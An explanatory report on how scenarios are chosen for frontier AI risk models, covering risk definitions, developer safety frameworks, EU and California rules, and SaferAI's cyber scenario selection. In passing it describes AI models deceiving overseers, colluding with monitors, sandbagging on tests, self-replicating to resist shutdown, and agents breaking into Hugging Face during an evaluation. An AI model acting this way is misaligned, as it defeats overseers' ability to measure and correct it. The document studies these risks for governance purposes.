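# How threat scenarios are chosen for frontier AI risk models

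## Risk models and the place of scenarios in them

A risk model is a structured estimate of how likely an activity is to cause harm and how bad the harm would be. Engineers have built such models for nuclear power stations and aircraft for decades. Researchers are now trying to do the same for frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose AI of the day. This work focuses mainly on three risks: people using the systems for cyberattacks, someone using them to develop a biological weapon, and loss of control, in which a system acts against the intentions of those responsible for it and they cannot stop or correct it.

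Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, divide risk modelling into scenario building and risk estimation. Scenario building lays out the causal steps that lead from a source of danger, such as a model's skill at finding software flaws, to real-world harm. Risk estimation assigns a likelihood and a severity to a scenario. The causal steps form a pathway, and a scenario is a pathway specified in enough detail to estimate, for example with a particular type of attacker, target and method. There are far more scenarios than anyone can estimate, so modellers estimate only a selection. How much the omitted scenarios matter depends on how risk is defined.

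### Risk as a list

To ask about a risk, on the account that Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, gave, is to ask three things. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? An answer to all three is a triplet: a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its damage *x*. One triplet covers one way for things to go wrong. The risk of the whole activity is the set of them:

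$$R = \{(s_i, p_i, x_i)\}, \quad i = 1, 2, \ldots, N$$

Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, gave the simple example of a fire or explosion with a likelihood of 0.01% and a consequence of $100,000 in damage, two injuries, environmental problems and some embarrassment. A real analysis lists many such scenarios in a table, and Kaplan and Garrick define risk as the whole table. They disliked the common formula "probability times consequence" because it treats a rare catastrophe and a frequent nuisance as equal whenever their products match.

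The list of scenarios is part of the definition of risk. Two analysts with the same data and arithmetic will therefore report different risks if one includes more scenarios than the other.

Each row is a category of events. "Pipe break", for example, covers breaks of many kinds and sizes, each with slightly different damage. Kaplan and Garrick wanted the categories not to overlap, so that no event counts twice.

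Kaplan and Garrick also responded to critics of the 1975 US reactor safety study, who had argued that a finite analysis cannot cover an infinite list of things that could go wrong, and that the scenarios to worry about are the ones nobody has thought of. They accepted the point and proposed adding a row labelled "other" to the table of scenarios, with its own probability. The evidence for that probability is that nothing in the row has happened yet, since any scenario that had happened would have its own row. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, can be used to work out how much weight a record of that length deserves. An explicit allowance of this kind is called a residual term. It depends on the length of the record, and for frontier AI the record is short and the technology keeps changing as the record accumulates.

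By 1997 Kaplan was defining risk as the *complete* set of triplets, and explained that analysts want all the possible scenarios, "or at least all the important ones". That concession is sensible, but it means someone has to judge which scenarios are important before anyone has estimated them.

### The equation for one scenario

Within a single row, the modellers need a way to get from facts about attackers and defences to a number. For deliberate misuse, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, use four factors:

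*expected annual harm = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × harm per success*

Suppose 20 criminal gangs target hospitals with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Each gang makes 5 attempts a year, 4% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the hospital $2 million. These invented figures give 100 attempts, 4 expected successes and $8 million in expected harm a year.

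The 4% has parts of its own. An attack is a sequence, and each step has a probability given that the earlier ones worked: getting into the network (0.2), spreading to the machines that matter (0.5), locking them before anyone notices (0.5), extracting payment (0.8). Multiplied together these give 0.04. Now suppose an AI system comes along that writes better phishing emails and takes over some of the tedious work:

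| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 20 | 30 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 5 | 8 |
| Probability of success | 4% | 5% |
| Harm per success | $2 million | $2 million |
| Expected annual harm | $8 million | $24 million |

The rise from 4% to 5% comes entirely from the step of getting in, which goes from 0.2 to 0.25. The expected harm tripled even though no factor grew by more than 60%, because the changes multiply.

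Modellers get a total for a domain by repeating this calculation for every scenario on the list and adding the results. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses a simplified version in which a single term for attack volume replaces the terms for actors and attempts. For each scenario, it subtracts the harm expected without AI from the harm expected with it, then sums the differences. A scenario that is not on the list adds nothing to the total.

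The equation is the kind of product that Kaplan and Garrick warned against. An expected loss of $8 million a year could mean four mid-sized attacks or a 1% chance of an $800 million disaster. Modellers recover some of the information lost in the multiplication by using ranges instead of single figures. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws a random value for each factor from its range, calculates the result, and repeats this many times to produce a spread of possible totals. Murray and colleagues note that the ranges in their own model express uncertainty about the average, not the full variety of outcomes, so their method probably understates risk where a few extreme events cause most of the damage. They would model such events separately.

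### Baseline, uplift and the source of the numbers

The left-hand column of the table above shows the baseline risk, which is the risk when attackers get no significant help from AI. For cyber offence, analysts can estimate it from crime figures, incident reports and past cases. Murray and colleagues note that loss of control has no baseline in this sense, because the harm cannot occur without the AI system.

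Even for misuse, it is unclear what baseline to use. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, ask whether the comparison should be with a world without AI or with the world as it is now, including rival companies' systems. They also worry that if the baseline includes systems competitors are expected to release, every developer could use the others' recklessness to excuse its own. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that developers use different baselines, which makes their claims hard to compare.

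Uplift is the change that access to an AI system makes to the total, or to one factor, relative to the baseline. In the invented case, it is $16 million a year, or a factor of three. The absolute figure usually matters more. Koessler and colleagues observe that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) separates uplift into more attacks, a better chance that each succeeds, and access to larger and better defended victims.

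Modellers cannot observe how many gangs will succeed with an unreleased AI system, so they use a risk indicator, which is something measurable about the system from which they infer a factor in the risk model. The indicator is usually a score on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, but red-teaming results and incident reports could also serve. Touzet and colleagues stress that a capability score is an input to a risk model, not its output.

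Modellers use expert judgement to estimate a factor from a score, and they collect it by a set procedure known as expert elicitation. A typical question is how likely it is that a criminal group with full access to an AI system could develop a certain type of malware, if a given task is the hardest one the system can reliably do. In the procedure that Murray and colleagues follow, each expert first answers alone, giving a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two values. The group then discusses the answers, everyone revises their own, and the organisers combine the revised answers.

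Modelling one scenario can take up to a month of part-time effort from people who know both AI and the domain. Such people are scarce, and this is clearly one reason the lists of scenarios are short. The non-profit SaferAI modelled nine cyber scenarios, but a human panel covered only one of them, and the team experimented with using language models in the role of experts to produce estimates at scale. In the cyber report by Murray and colleagues, the nine human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. This is a problem because quantities have no upper bound and can dominate the product.

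### Risk tolerance

A total risk estimate is of little use to a decision-maker without a limit to compare it with. A risk tolerance sets that limit by stating how likely a given severity of harm may be. Koessler and colleagues, who call it a risk threshold, cite the US rule that a failure which would prevent an aircraft from continuing safely to land should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. UK nuclear regulators treat a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Setting the limit beforehand prevents a company from choosing one to fit its estimate. However, it also creates a new incentive to produce a low estimate, which a company can do without falsifying any figures by including only a few scenarios.

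The limit and the estimate therefore have to cover the same risks. US regulators of rocket launches used to set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers: explosive debris, toxic release and blast. They later replaced these with a combined limit of 100 in a million, roughly the sum of the three. A launch with a debris risk of 60 in a million would fail the old debris limit, but it would appear to meet the combined limit if nobody had calculated the risks from toxic release and blast. Comparing an AI risk total based on a handful of scenarios with a limit for the whole domain invites the same mistake. Murray and colleagues say that the analyst must first establish how each modelled scenario relates to the wider class it represents, and then translate the general limit to the level of that scenario.

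Kaplan and Garrick argued that no risk is acceptable in isolation, only as part of an option with its own costs and benefits. If another option offers the same benefit with less risk, the riskier one is unacceptable, however small its risk. A fixed tolerance is less flexible, but it gives outsiders a rule they can check.

### Where choice enters

People choose the scope of a risk model at three levels: which domains to assess, which scenarios to model within a domain, and which steps and harms to count within a scenario.

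A risk domain is a broad kind of harm, such as cyber offence or biological weapons. Murray and colleagues aim their method at the domains that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats as systemic, and do not claim it applies to harms that build up diffusely over time, such as labour market disruption. A risk model does not estimate harms outside its chosen domains, however large they may be.

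Within a domain, the modellers apply screening rules, which are stated reasons for keeping or dropping a scenario. For instance, they may keep scenarios that have been common in the past or that AI seems likely to make easier. The remaining scenarios are usually representative, each standing for a class of similar ones. Safety engineers can also choose other kinds. *Risk Assessment*, by Haugen and Rausand, distinguishes the representative scenario from the worst one that is physically possible and the worst that is reasonably believable. A list of typical attacks suits an estimate of average yearly losses, but it may be almost no help in estimating losses in the worst year.

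Choices within a scenario get less attention. Splitting an attack into finer steps makes each step easier to estimate, but it also ties the estimate to particular routes. Experts who estimate phishing and then software flaws cannot allow for methods that nobody has written down, as they could if asked whether a group will get in. The standard correction is a "leak" term for causes outside the diagram. Murray and colleagues set theirs to zero for simplicity, while acknowledging that real attackers may have other paths.

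The baseline in a risk model also depends on what counts as harm. Anterola and colleagues adopt an estimate of about $500 billion a year for the worldwide cost of cybercrime without AI, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. It includes direct losses, response costs and spending on defence, but not stolen intellectual property or damaged reputations. Victims reported losses of $16.6 billion to the FBI in 2024, roughly a thirtieth of that estimate. The two figures differ in geography and reporting as well as in definition, and Anterola and colleagues treat the FBI's only as a lower bound. Still, an analyst who started from reported losses would get a far smaller baseline for the same attacks.

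### Who builds the models, and what developers use instead

AI developers, non-profits, universities and governments all contribute to risk modeling. SaferAI has published both a general method and its application to cyberattacks. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), where Koessler and colleagues wrote their paper, has worked on the limits that risk estimates should meet. Governments already have experience with the general technique. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the 1975 reactor study, and the British government's National Risk Register plots threats from pandemics to cyberattacks by likelihood and impact. For frontier AI, the EU has given the task to developers. Those who sign its Code of Practice commit to modeling systemic risks with "state of the art" methods, but Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, point out that the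 Code does not define the phrase and that specialists have not agreed on a definition.

Most developers' published safety frameworks use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability in an AI system that trigger extra safeguards. These thresholds don't include an estimate of how much harm would follow. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found them in 9 of the 12 policies it compared (cited by Anterola and colleagues). OpenAI's "High" level for cyber, for example, covers a model that can automate complete operations against reasonably hardened targets. One Google DeepMind threshold is closer to a statement of risk, because it refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale".

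There is a good case for basing decisions on capability thresholds, because capabilities are much easier to test than risks are to estimate. SaferAI's own team advises against using the exact figures from its cyber models for decisions at this stage. Koessler and colleagues recommend that, for now, companies use risk models to help set capability thresholds and then rely mainly on those thresholds to make decisions. Companies still need scenarios to set the thresholds. A threshold for automated attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets, for example, depends on a view about who would attack such targets and what those attackers currently lack.

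## Which kinds of harm developers agree to assess

In its published safety framework, a company chooses its risk domains and sets its capability thresholds before anyone writes a scenario. Companies handle many other harms through usage policies, account monitoring and ordinary product testing. They set no capability thresholds for those harms, so they have little reason to build risk models for them.

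METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covers twelve company frameworks as they stood in December 2025. Eleven include biological or chemical weapons, ten include cyberattacks, and six include AI systems that speed up AI research. Four include loss of control, or five if Microsoft's "advanced autonomy" counts. Only Google DeepMind and the chipmaker NVIDIA include manipulation. Cohere's list differs from the others and covers malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code. METR's entry for Anthropic describes version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic rewrote in February 2026 around published risk reports. Anthropic also reports on the risk of sabotage by its own models.

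### The admission criteria

The nearest thing to a shared account of what belongs on the list is the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). The Forum is an industry body whose members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It gives four features of a harm that suits a safety framework:

- Heightened marginal risk: the model adds to the danger, beyond what existing tools such as search engines already make possible.
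- Severity and scale: many people could suffer severe harm, or the economic damage could run to tens of billions of dollars.
- Credibility: there is a believable pathway to extreme harm, even if an unlikely one.
- Velocity and irreversibility: the harm could arrive at once or be impossible to undo, so the developer might have no time to react.

Companies find candidates through threat modelling, or working out who might use a model to do harm and by what steps. Analysts can start from a disaster, such as a cyberattack that crashes a financial market, and look for the points where AI would help. They can also start from what a model can do and trace what harm might follow. The Forum recommends doing both, then checking any new candidates against the four features.

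OpenAI had published similar criteria two months earlier, crediting Meta's framework as one influence. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. All of these correspond closely to the Forum's features except "measurable", which means that OpenAI can build or borrow tests whose results closely follow a model's potential to cause the harm.

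A capability that meets all five criteria becomes a Tracked Category. OpenAI tests for it before every major release and requires adequate safeguards before deploying a model that reaches the "High" threshold. At the "Critical" threshold, safeguards must also be in place during development. The three Tracked Categories are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research, including research on the system itself). A capability that falls short of the criteria but could still contribute to severe harm may become a Research Category. OpenAI promises to study the threats in these categories and work on ways to measure them.

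### What the criteria keep out

The severity criterion probably excludes the most harms, and its threshold varies widely between documents. The lowest threshold in the table below comes from California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, a 2025 law usually called SB 53.

| Where the line comes from | Harm to people | Economic harm |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
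| Frontier Model Forum | Severe harm to "many people" | Tens of billions of dollars |
| UK National Risk Register ("catastrophic") | More than 1,000 deaths | Tens of billions of pounds |
| SB 53 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion, in a single incident |

A cyberattack that cost $5 billion could count as a catastrophe in California but would fall far below OpenAI's damage threshold. Whether a harm qualifies also depends on whether the analyst adds separate incidents together. The $500 billion a year that Anterola and colleagues attribute to cybercrime exceeds OpenAI's damage threshold, but only as the sum of a vast number of separate crimes. OpenAI does consider such totals, since its "High" threshold for cybersecurity is partly about models that would increase the volume of existing attacks. California's definition applies to single incidents, so many small frauds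 would not meet it, however large their total.

The "net new" criterion excludes fewer harms than its name suggests. The harm must be one that nobody could bring about with the tools of around 2021 "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". Ransomware is old, but a novice using it against a thousand companies at once would count as new because of both the scale and the actor. The criterion does exclude help that people could already get from a search engine or a textbook.

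The baseline a developer uses to judge a new model's added risk affects which harms it assesses. Anthropic, in the policy that the Frontier Model Forum surveyed, measured a model's risk before safeguards against a fixed 2023 baseline. Meta compares a new model with everything that already exists, including other frontier models, and Microsoft's baseline includes models that anyone can download. A domain that qualifies under a fixed baseline stays on the list, but under a moving one it can drop off as soon as a competitor releases a model with the same ability, even though the danger to the public has not shrunk. The Forum calls the gradual version of this problem "risk creep". If ten successive models each add 3% to the risk, no single release looks significant, but the total risk rises by 34%.

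OpenAI's framework has a related provision for safeguards. If a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable protections, OpenAI may relax its own in that area, provided that it announces the change, judges that overall risk will not rise meaningfully, and stays more protective than the competitor. This can weaken protection in a domain that remains on the list. Coggins (2025) makes a broader claim in the title of the paper *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*.

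Requiring a plausible pathway excludes speculative harms, and developers do need some way to avoid assessing an endless list of imagined disasters. But the requirement also excludes every harm whose mechanism nobody has worked out yet. Kaplan and Garrick's "other" row, which allows for scenarios that nobody has listed, could never meet it, because that row has no pathway by definition.

The last criterion, that a harm be instantaneous or irremediable, excludes harms that build up slowly, such as dependence on chatbots or declining trust in what people read, unless they are irremediable. This is sensible because a framework's strongest measure is to halt a release, which matters most when there will be no time to respond afterwards. But a company that wanted to include a gradual harm could argue that it is irremediable. OpenAI included AI self-improvement on the ground that it is "potentially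 irremediable", even though faster research does not injure anyone directly.

### Domains that moved

OpenAI's list has changed more visibly than most. OpenAI (2023) called the first version of its Preparedness Framework a living document, and the April 2025 revision substantially rearranged the categories. The company has since published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its obligations under SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice, and the same dangers have a different status in the two documents.

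| Domain | 2023 version | April 2025 version | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Tracked | Outside the framework | Included as harmful manipulation, without tiers |
| AI self-improvement | Part of "model autonomy" | Tracked | Part of loss of control |
| Autonomous replication | Part of "model autonomy" | Research | Part of loss of control, exploratory tiers |
| Undermining safeguards | No category of its own | Research | Part of loss of control, exploratory tiers |
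| Nuclear and radiological | Tracked | Research | Included, but the upper tiers describe biological and chemical threats |

Persuasion is the most disputed removal. OpenAI argued in 2025 that many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level", such as standards and laws for tracing where online content came from, and that persuasion risks do not fit its framework's definition of severe harm. It did not explain why large-scale manipulation could never meet that definition. OpenAI is unlikely to have removed persuasion because it is hard to measure, since it had been a Tracked Category and researchers can test it by experiment. A more likely reason is that manipulation tends to do its damage gradually and through many other causes. OpenAI kept its ban on using its products for political campaigning and continued to investigate influence operations. Shyam Krishna of the research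 institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that the company seemed to be treating persuasion as a societal and regulatory issue instead of a core risk.

OpenAI split its old category of model autonomy into three. It kept self-improvement because a rapid, hard-to-track acceleration in AI abilities could have severe consequences that are difficult to predict. It moved the other two to Research Categories, saying their threat models were "not yet sufficiently mature". Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction. Autonomous replication and adaptation is the ability of a system to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and gather resources.

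OpenAI pointed out that building a nuclear weapon takes classified expertise, fissile material and specialised equipment. It concluded that nobody could fully study the risk outside a classified setting. It also promised to give nuclear risks priority in its research, describing them as probably much more severe than radiological ones.

Undermining safeguards, a new entry, covers a model that deceives its overseers, colludes with other models monitoring it, or plants weaknesses in the code meant to contain it. As a Research Category, it has no threshold of its own. If a model has reached "High" or "Critical" in a Tracked Category, OpenAI's case for its safeguards must also hold up against any such behaviour OpenAI has found. A model that was very good at deceiving its overseers but scored below "High" in every Tracked Category would not trigger any safeguard requirements. Even among the Tracked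 Categories, only cybersecurity requires safeguards against a misaligned model at the "High" level, as *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the update, also notes.

Five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, announced a third version of Google DeepMind's framework, covering more domains. They presented the change as part of an evidence-based effort to stay ahead of emerging risks. METR lists harmful manipulation and misalignment among the domains of that version, along with weapons, cyberattacks and machine-learning research. DeepMind sets its thresholds by analysing the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and working out the minimum abilities a model would need to follow them. That procedure does not require the harm to be sudden, which may partly explain why manipulation qualified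 at DeepMind but not at OpenAI. Two competent teams looked at much the same evidence and reached opposite decisions, so the evidence alone cannot have determined their choices.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework was still in force in the autumn of 2026. In July 2026 the company's own agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security evaluation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, describes the safeguards that followed, and in it the company writes that it needs a broader approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". On 1 September it designated its new model Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity. It had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still links to the 2025 update as the standard the company applied.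 Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* reported that the company was working on a framework to codify its new practices for training runs.

### What the law requires

Developers that sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to assess four systemic risks, even if their own criteria would not have selected them: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, considering threats to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole.

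For each risk on the resulting list, the signatory must develop scenarios, build a risk model from them, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. It must also set risk tiers. Under the rule METR quotes, signatories define the tiers in terms of model capabilities, possibly with other measures added. The tiers must be "measurable" and include at least one that the model has not yet reached.

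The Code leaves most of the substantive decisions to the developer. The number of scenarios and their level of detail have to be appropriate, so one company could justify three scenarios for cyber offence and another could justify thirty. The modelling has to be "state of the art", a term the Code doesn't define. The estimates may be qualitative. The developer also decides where to set the tiers and how much risk is acceptable.

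SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

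This definition is narrower than the Code in two ways. It has no category for manipulation, and its wording counts a cyberattack only if the model acted without meaningful human oversight. That seems to leave out attacks by a criminal who directs an AI assistant step by step, however large the damage. The law also excludes risks from information that is publicly available in similar form from a source other than an AI model. This is a version of the net-new test, but a company cannot use it to exclude a risk because a competitor's model already provides similar information.

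The statute requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. It does not set the thresholds or the number of scenarios that should support them, so a developer can comply by honestly describing a short list of scenarios.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, a good example of what such rules achieve in practice, covers all four of the Code's risks and uses the threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion. OpenAI maintains that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, so the company now has two definitions of serious harm, whose dollar thresholds differ by a factor of more than 100. It estimates the probability and severity of harm from cyber offence, weapons and loss of control, and sets three tiers for each, though it describes the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory except where they concern self-improvement.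 It sets no tiers for manipulation, explaining that its approach is still at an early stage and that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it.

The law has thus led OpenAI to put manipulation back on its list, but not to estimate the risk. A domain without tiers does not seem to satisfy the Code's rule that every identified risk should have measurable tiers. The most charitable reading is that OpenAI considers its work on manipulation unfinished.

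### Does a risk have to be measurable?

The argument for OpenAI's measurability criterion is that without a test for a danger, no result can trigger the safeguards. The decision then rests on the judgement of executives who have strong commercial reasons to release the model, and outsiders cannot check whether the company kept its promise. The Frontier Model Forum argues that tying safeguards to thresholds in this "if-then" way avoids both spending on them too early and adding them too late. The EU Code also requires measurable tiers, so its drafters evidently saw some merit in the idea.

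Events in August 2026 offer some support for this. When OpenAI had early evidence that Astra might meet the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold, it applied its strictest security requirements to all work involving the model. Many research workloads stopped until they could meet the new standard. OpenAI would have found that disruption harder to justify if it had only a general concern about hacking. The threshold was only part of the reason, though, because the Hugging Face incident was also pushing OpenAI toward stricter security.

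The argument against this criterion is that it favours dangers people already understand. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that the framework applies only to specific, named and measurable harms. OpenAI's biological weapons tests follow the five stages of making and using a weapon, from the initial idea to release, and specialists could write questions for each stage because the stages are known. Nobody can write an equally detailed test for a system that keeps itself running on stolen servers, because there is no established process to break into steps. Requiring measurement therefore removes the least understood domains first, which fits the reasons OpenAI gave for downgrading replication and long-range autonomy.

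The nuclear case is slightly different because governments understand nuclear weapons very well, but OpenAI cannot test for the risk without classified information. Here the criterion reflects who holds the knowledge, and it helped to downgrade a danger that OpenAI itself considers exceptionally severe. The physical obstacles to building a bomb are a separate and better reason to give that danger less weight.

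Deception is harder to assess. A capability test works only if the model shows its real ability, and OpenAI lists sandbagging, meaning deliberate underperformance on tests, as a separate Research Category. A model that sandbags well will look harmless in every domain, including the tracked ones. An evaluator who wants solid measurements before taking sandbagging seriously may be waiting for evidence that sandbagging would hide. Where OpenAI detects sandbagging, its framework allows it to assume a cautious upper limit for the model's ability instead of using the test result.

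OpenAI answers the general objection with its Research Categories, for which it promises to do the work that would make a risk measurable. This is a good answer in principle, but almost seventeen months later the company was still applying the 2025 framework, so it had not promoted any of the five Research Categories in a published version. Categories on the main list naturally get good tests first, so a category outside it can stay unmeasured for a long time.

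Some of OpenAI's own practices also weaken the premise that safeguards need a domain-specific measurement. After the Hugging Face incident, it required monitoring in all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations that use tools, for every model "of Sol capability or higher". Sol is an earlier OpenAI model, so the requirement depends on general ability, not on a measured tendency to misbehave. OpenAI also writes in the Frontier Governance Framework that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, which likewise ties safeguards to a danger that nobody has measured well.

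According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed taking the first idea further in November 2026. He suggested that developers agree on limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and stay below them until they have better ways to understand and monitor AI behaviour. He acknowledged serious weaknesses: developers use different test data, perplexity does not translate directly into particular skills, and step-by-step reasoning makes a model more capable without changing its perplexity. Such a limit would give early warning of unlisted dangers, but modellers could not use it to predict which ones to expect or how bad they would be.

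The need for measurement is a strong argument when deciding where to set a threshold, but a much weaker reason to leave a domain out of the assessment. A risk model does not need a benchmark for every factor, and the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that developers' figures often come from expert consultation because there is little history to draw on. Experts can give a range for autonomous replication too, although it would be very wide and a company could be tempted to quote only the lower end. Leaving the domain out amounts to estimating its risk as zero, which hardly any of those experts would endorse.

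## How cyberattack scenarios are chosen

Most developers agree that cyberattacks are a risk domain, but few organisations have published an account of how an AI system's hacking skill would lead to damage, and fewer still explain why they modelled some kinds of attack and not others. SaferAI explains its choices in its methods paper and its cyber paper, both published in December 2025. The team narrowed 560 possible kinds of attack to nine.

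### From 560 combinations to nine

To tell one attack from another, the team considered the attacker, the target, the method, the aim and the quality of the target's defences. It kept only the first three, because the target mostly determines the quality of the defences, and the attacker and method mostly determine the aim. Where it could, it took its categories from existing lists so that others could repeat the exercise.

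The list of attackers comes from RAND, an American research institute, which grades hacking operations by "operational capacity", from OC1 to OC5. SaferAI also applies these labels to attackers, so an OC3 attacker can mount operations up to OC3. The last column of the table shows roughly how many attackers of each type there are. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) took these counts from a small survey of experts and forecasters.

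| Level | Comparable to | Time | Budget | Attackers at this level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | About 1 million |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | 10,000–100,000 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | 100–1,000 |
| OC4 | 100 specialists with state support | A year | Up to $10 million | 10–50 |
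| OC5 | 1,000 specialists ahead of published knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | About 5 |

The team chose targets from the American and British governments' lists of critical infrastructure sectors, such as finance, healthcare, energy and transport. It started with seven types of attack that researchers at Google DeepMind had identified. Murray and colleagues put the number of possible combinations at 560. They do not show the multiplication, but five levels of attacker, the 16 sectors on the American list and seven types of attack give that number.

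In the cyber paper, the team merged the 16 sectors into four groups: organisations with money or valuable data, such as banks and hospitals; those that interest foreign states, such as defence contractors; those that run industrial machinery, such as power and water companies; and transport and emergency services. This reduces the count to 140 before screening. Dams, nuclear plants, and food and agriculture are on the American list of 16 sectors but in none of the published groups.

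The team also worked with cybersecurity experts to revise the seven types of attack, because several types described only one step of an attack. Phishing, for instance, gets an attacker into a network, but the damage comes from what the attacker does next. The revised list contained whole attacks, such as ransomware and industrial sabotage.

Using infrastructure sectors as the list of targets leaves out private individuals, and therefore excludes a scam that empties a pensioner's savings account before any screening starts. By contrast, one of Meta's three cyber thresholds concerns widespread economic damage to individuals or companies through large-scale fraud and scams, according to the comparison of company thresholds in the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026).

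SaferAI refined its list over several rounds with four cybersecurity experts and arrived at these nine scenarios:

| | Scenario | Attacker | Target | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Phishing | OC1 | Money or data | Deceiving staff by email into misdirecting payments |
| 2 | Data breach | OC2 | Money or data | Entry with bought passwords, then theft and extortion |
| 3 | Access broker | OC2 | Money or data | Stealing passwords to sell to other criminals |
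| 4 | Denial of service | OC3 | Money or data | Flooding an online service until it fails |
| 5 | Small-company ransomware | OC3 | Money or data, small company | Entry through a software flaw, then stealing and locking files |
| 6 | Large-company ransomware | OC3 | Money or data, large company | As in 5 |
| 7 | Small infrastructure | OC4 | Industrial machinery, small facility | Sabotage and disruption |
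| 8 | Large infrastructure | OC4 | Industrial machinery, large facility | As in 7 |
| 9 | Espionage | OC5 | Of interest to foreign states | Stealing secrets with malware |

Six of the nine concern organisations with money or data. None covers transport or emergency services, although these made up one of the four groups.

### What the four rules remove

Murray and colleagues narrowed the combinations using four rules: historical prevalence, realism, expected uplift and removal of duplicates. Neither paper lists the rejected combinations, so outsiders have to infer each rule's effect from its wording, a few examples and the nine combinations that were kept.

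Under the rule of historical prevalence, the team favoured scenarios that are common in past data, such as deceptive emails and ransomware aimed at companies. This excludes rare attacks, even those that do enormous damage. For example, none of the nine scenarios is an attack by a worm, a malicious program that spreads from machine to machine by itself. Worms caused what are plausibly the two costliest cyberattacks ever, but major worm attacks come years apart.

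The realism rule removes combinations that the team judged unrealistic, such as a hobbyist attacking critical infrastructure, which people at OC1 generally cannot do without capable AI. But the model is meant to show what AI changes, and a developer would want to know whether its next system could enable a hobbyist to attack a power company. The Frontier Model Forum reports that its members' cyber thresholds have converged on two dangers: AI that helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and AI that carries out whole attacks without human help. The realism rule tends to exclude scenarios of the first kind, and SaferAI's nine scenarios barely cover the second because they all have human attackers.

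The team kept only scenarios in which it expected AI to make a non-negligible difference to the chance of success, the number of attacks or the strength of the defences attackers could take on. The cyber paper gives no example of a scenario that failed this test. A plausible one is the theft of an unencrypted laptop from a hospital, since AI would hardly help the thief. The rule saves effort because scenarios without uplift don't contribute to the added risk. But someone has to guess the result before running the model, and a wrongly rejected scenario would go unnoticed because nobody estimates its risk.

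Removing duplicates is the least controversial rule. Ransomware attacks on a bank and a hospital might follow much the same course, so one model could stand for both. The team deliberately kept two pairs of scenarios, 5 and 6, and 7 and 8, that differ only in the size of the target, to see whether AI lets attackers move up to bigger and better-defended victims. These pairs are the closest the list comes to covering the question that the realism rule leaves out.

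### Narrowing inside a scenario

A description such as "ransomware against a small company" still covers many different attacks. To quantify such a scenario, the team had to decide what happens, who is attacked, and which losses count.

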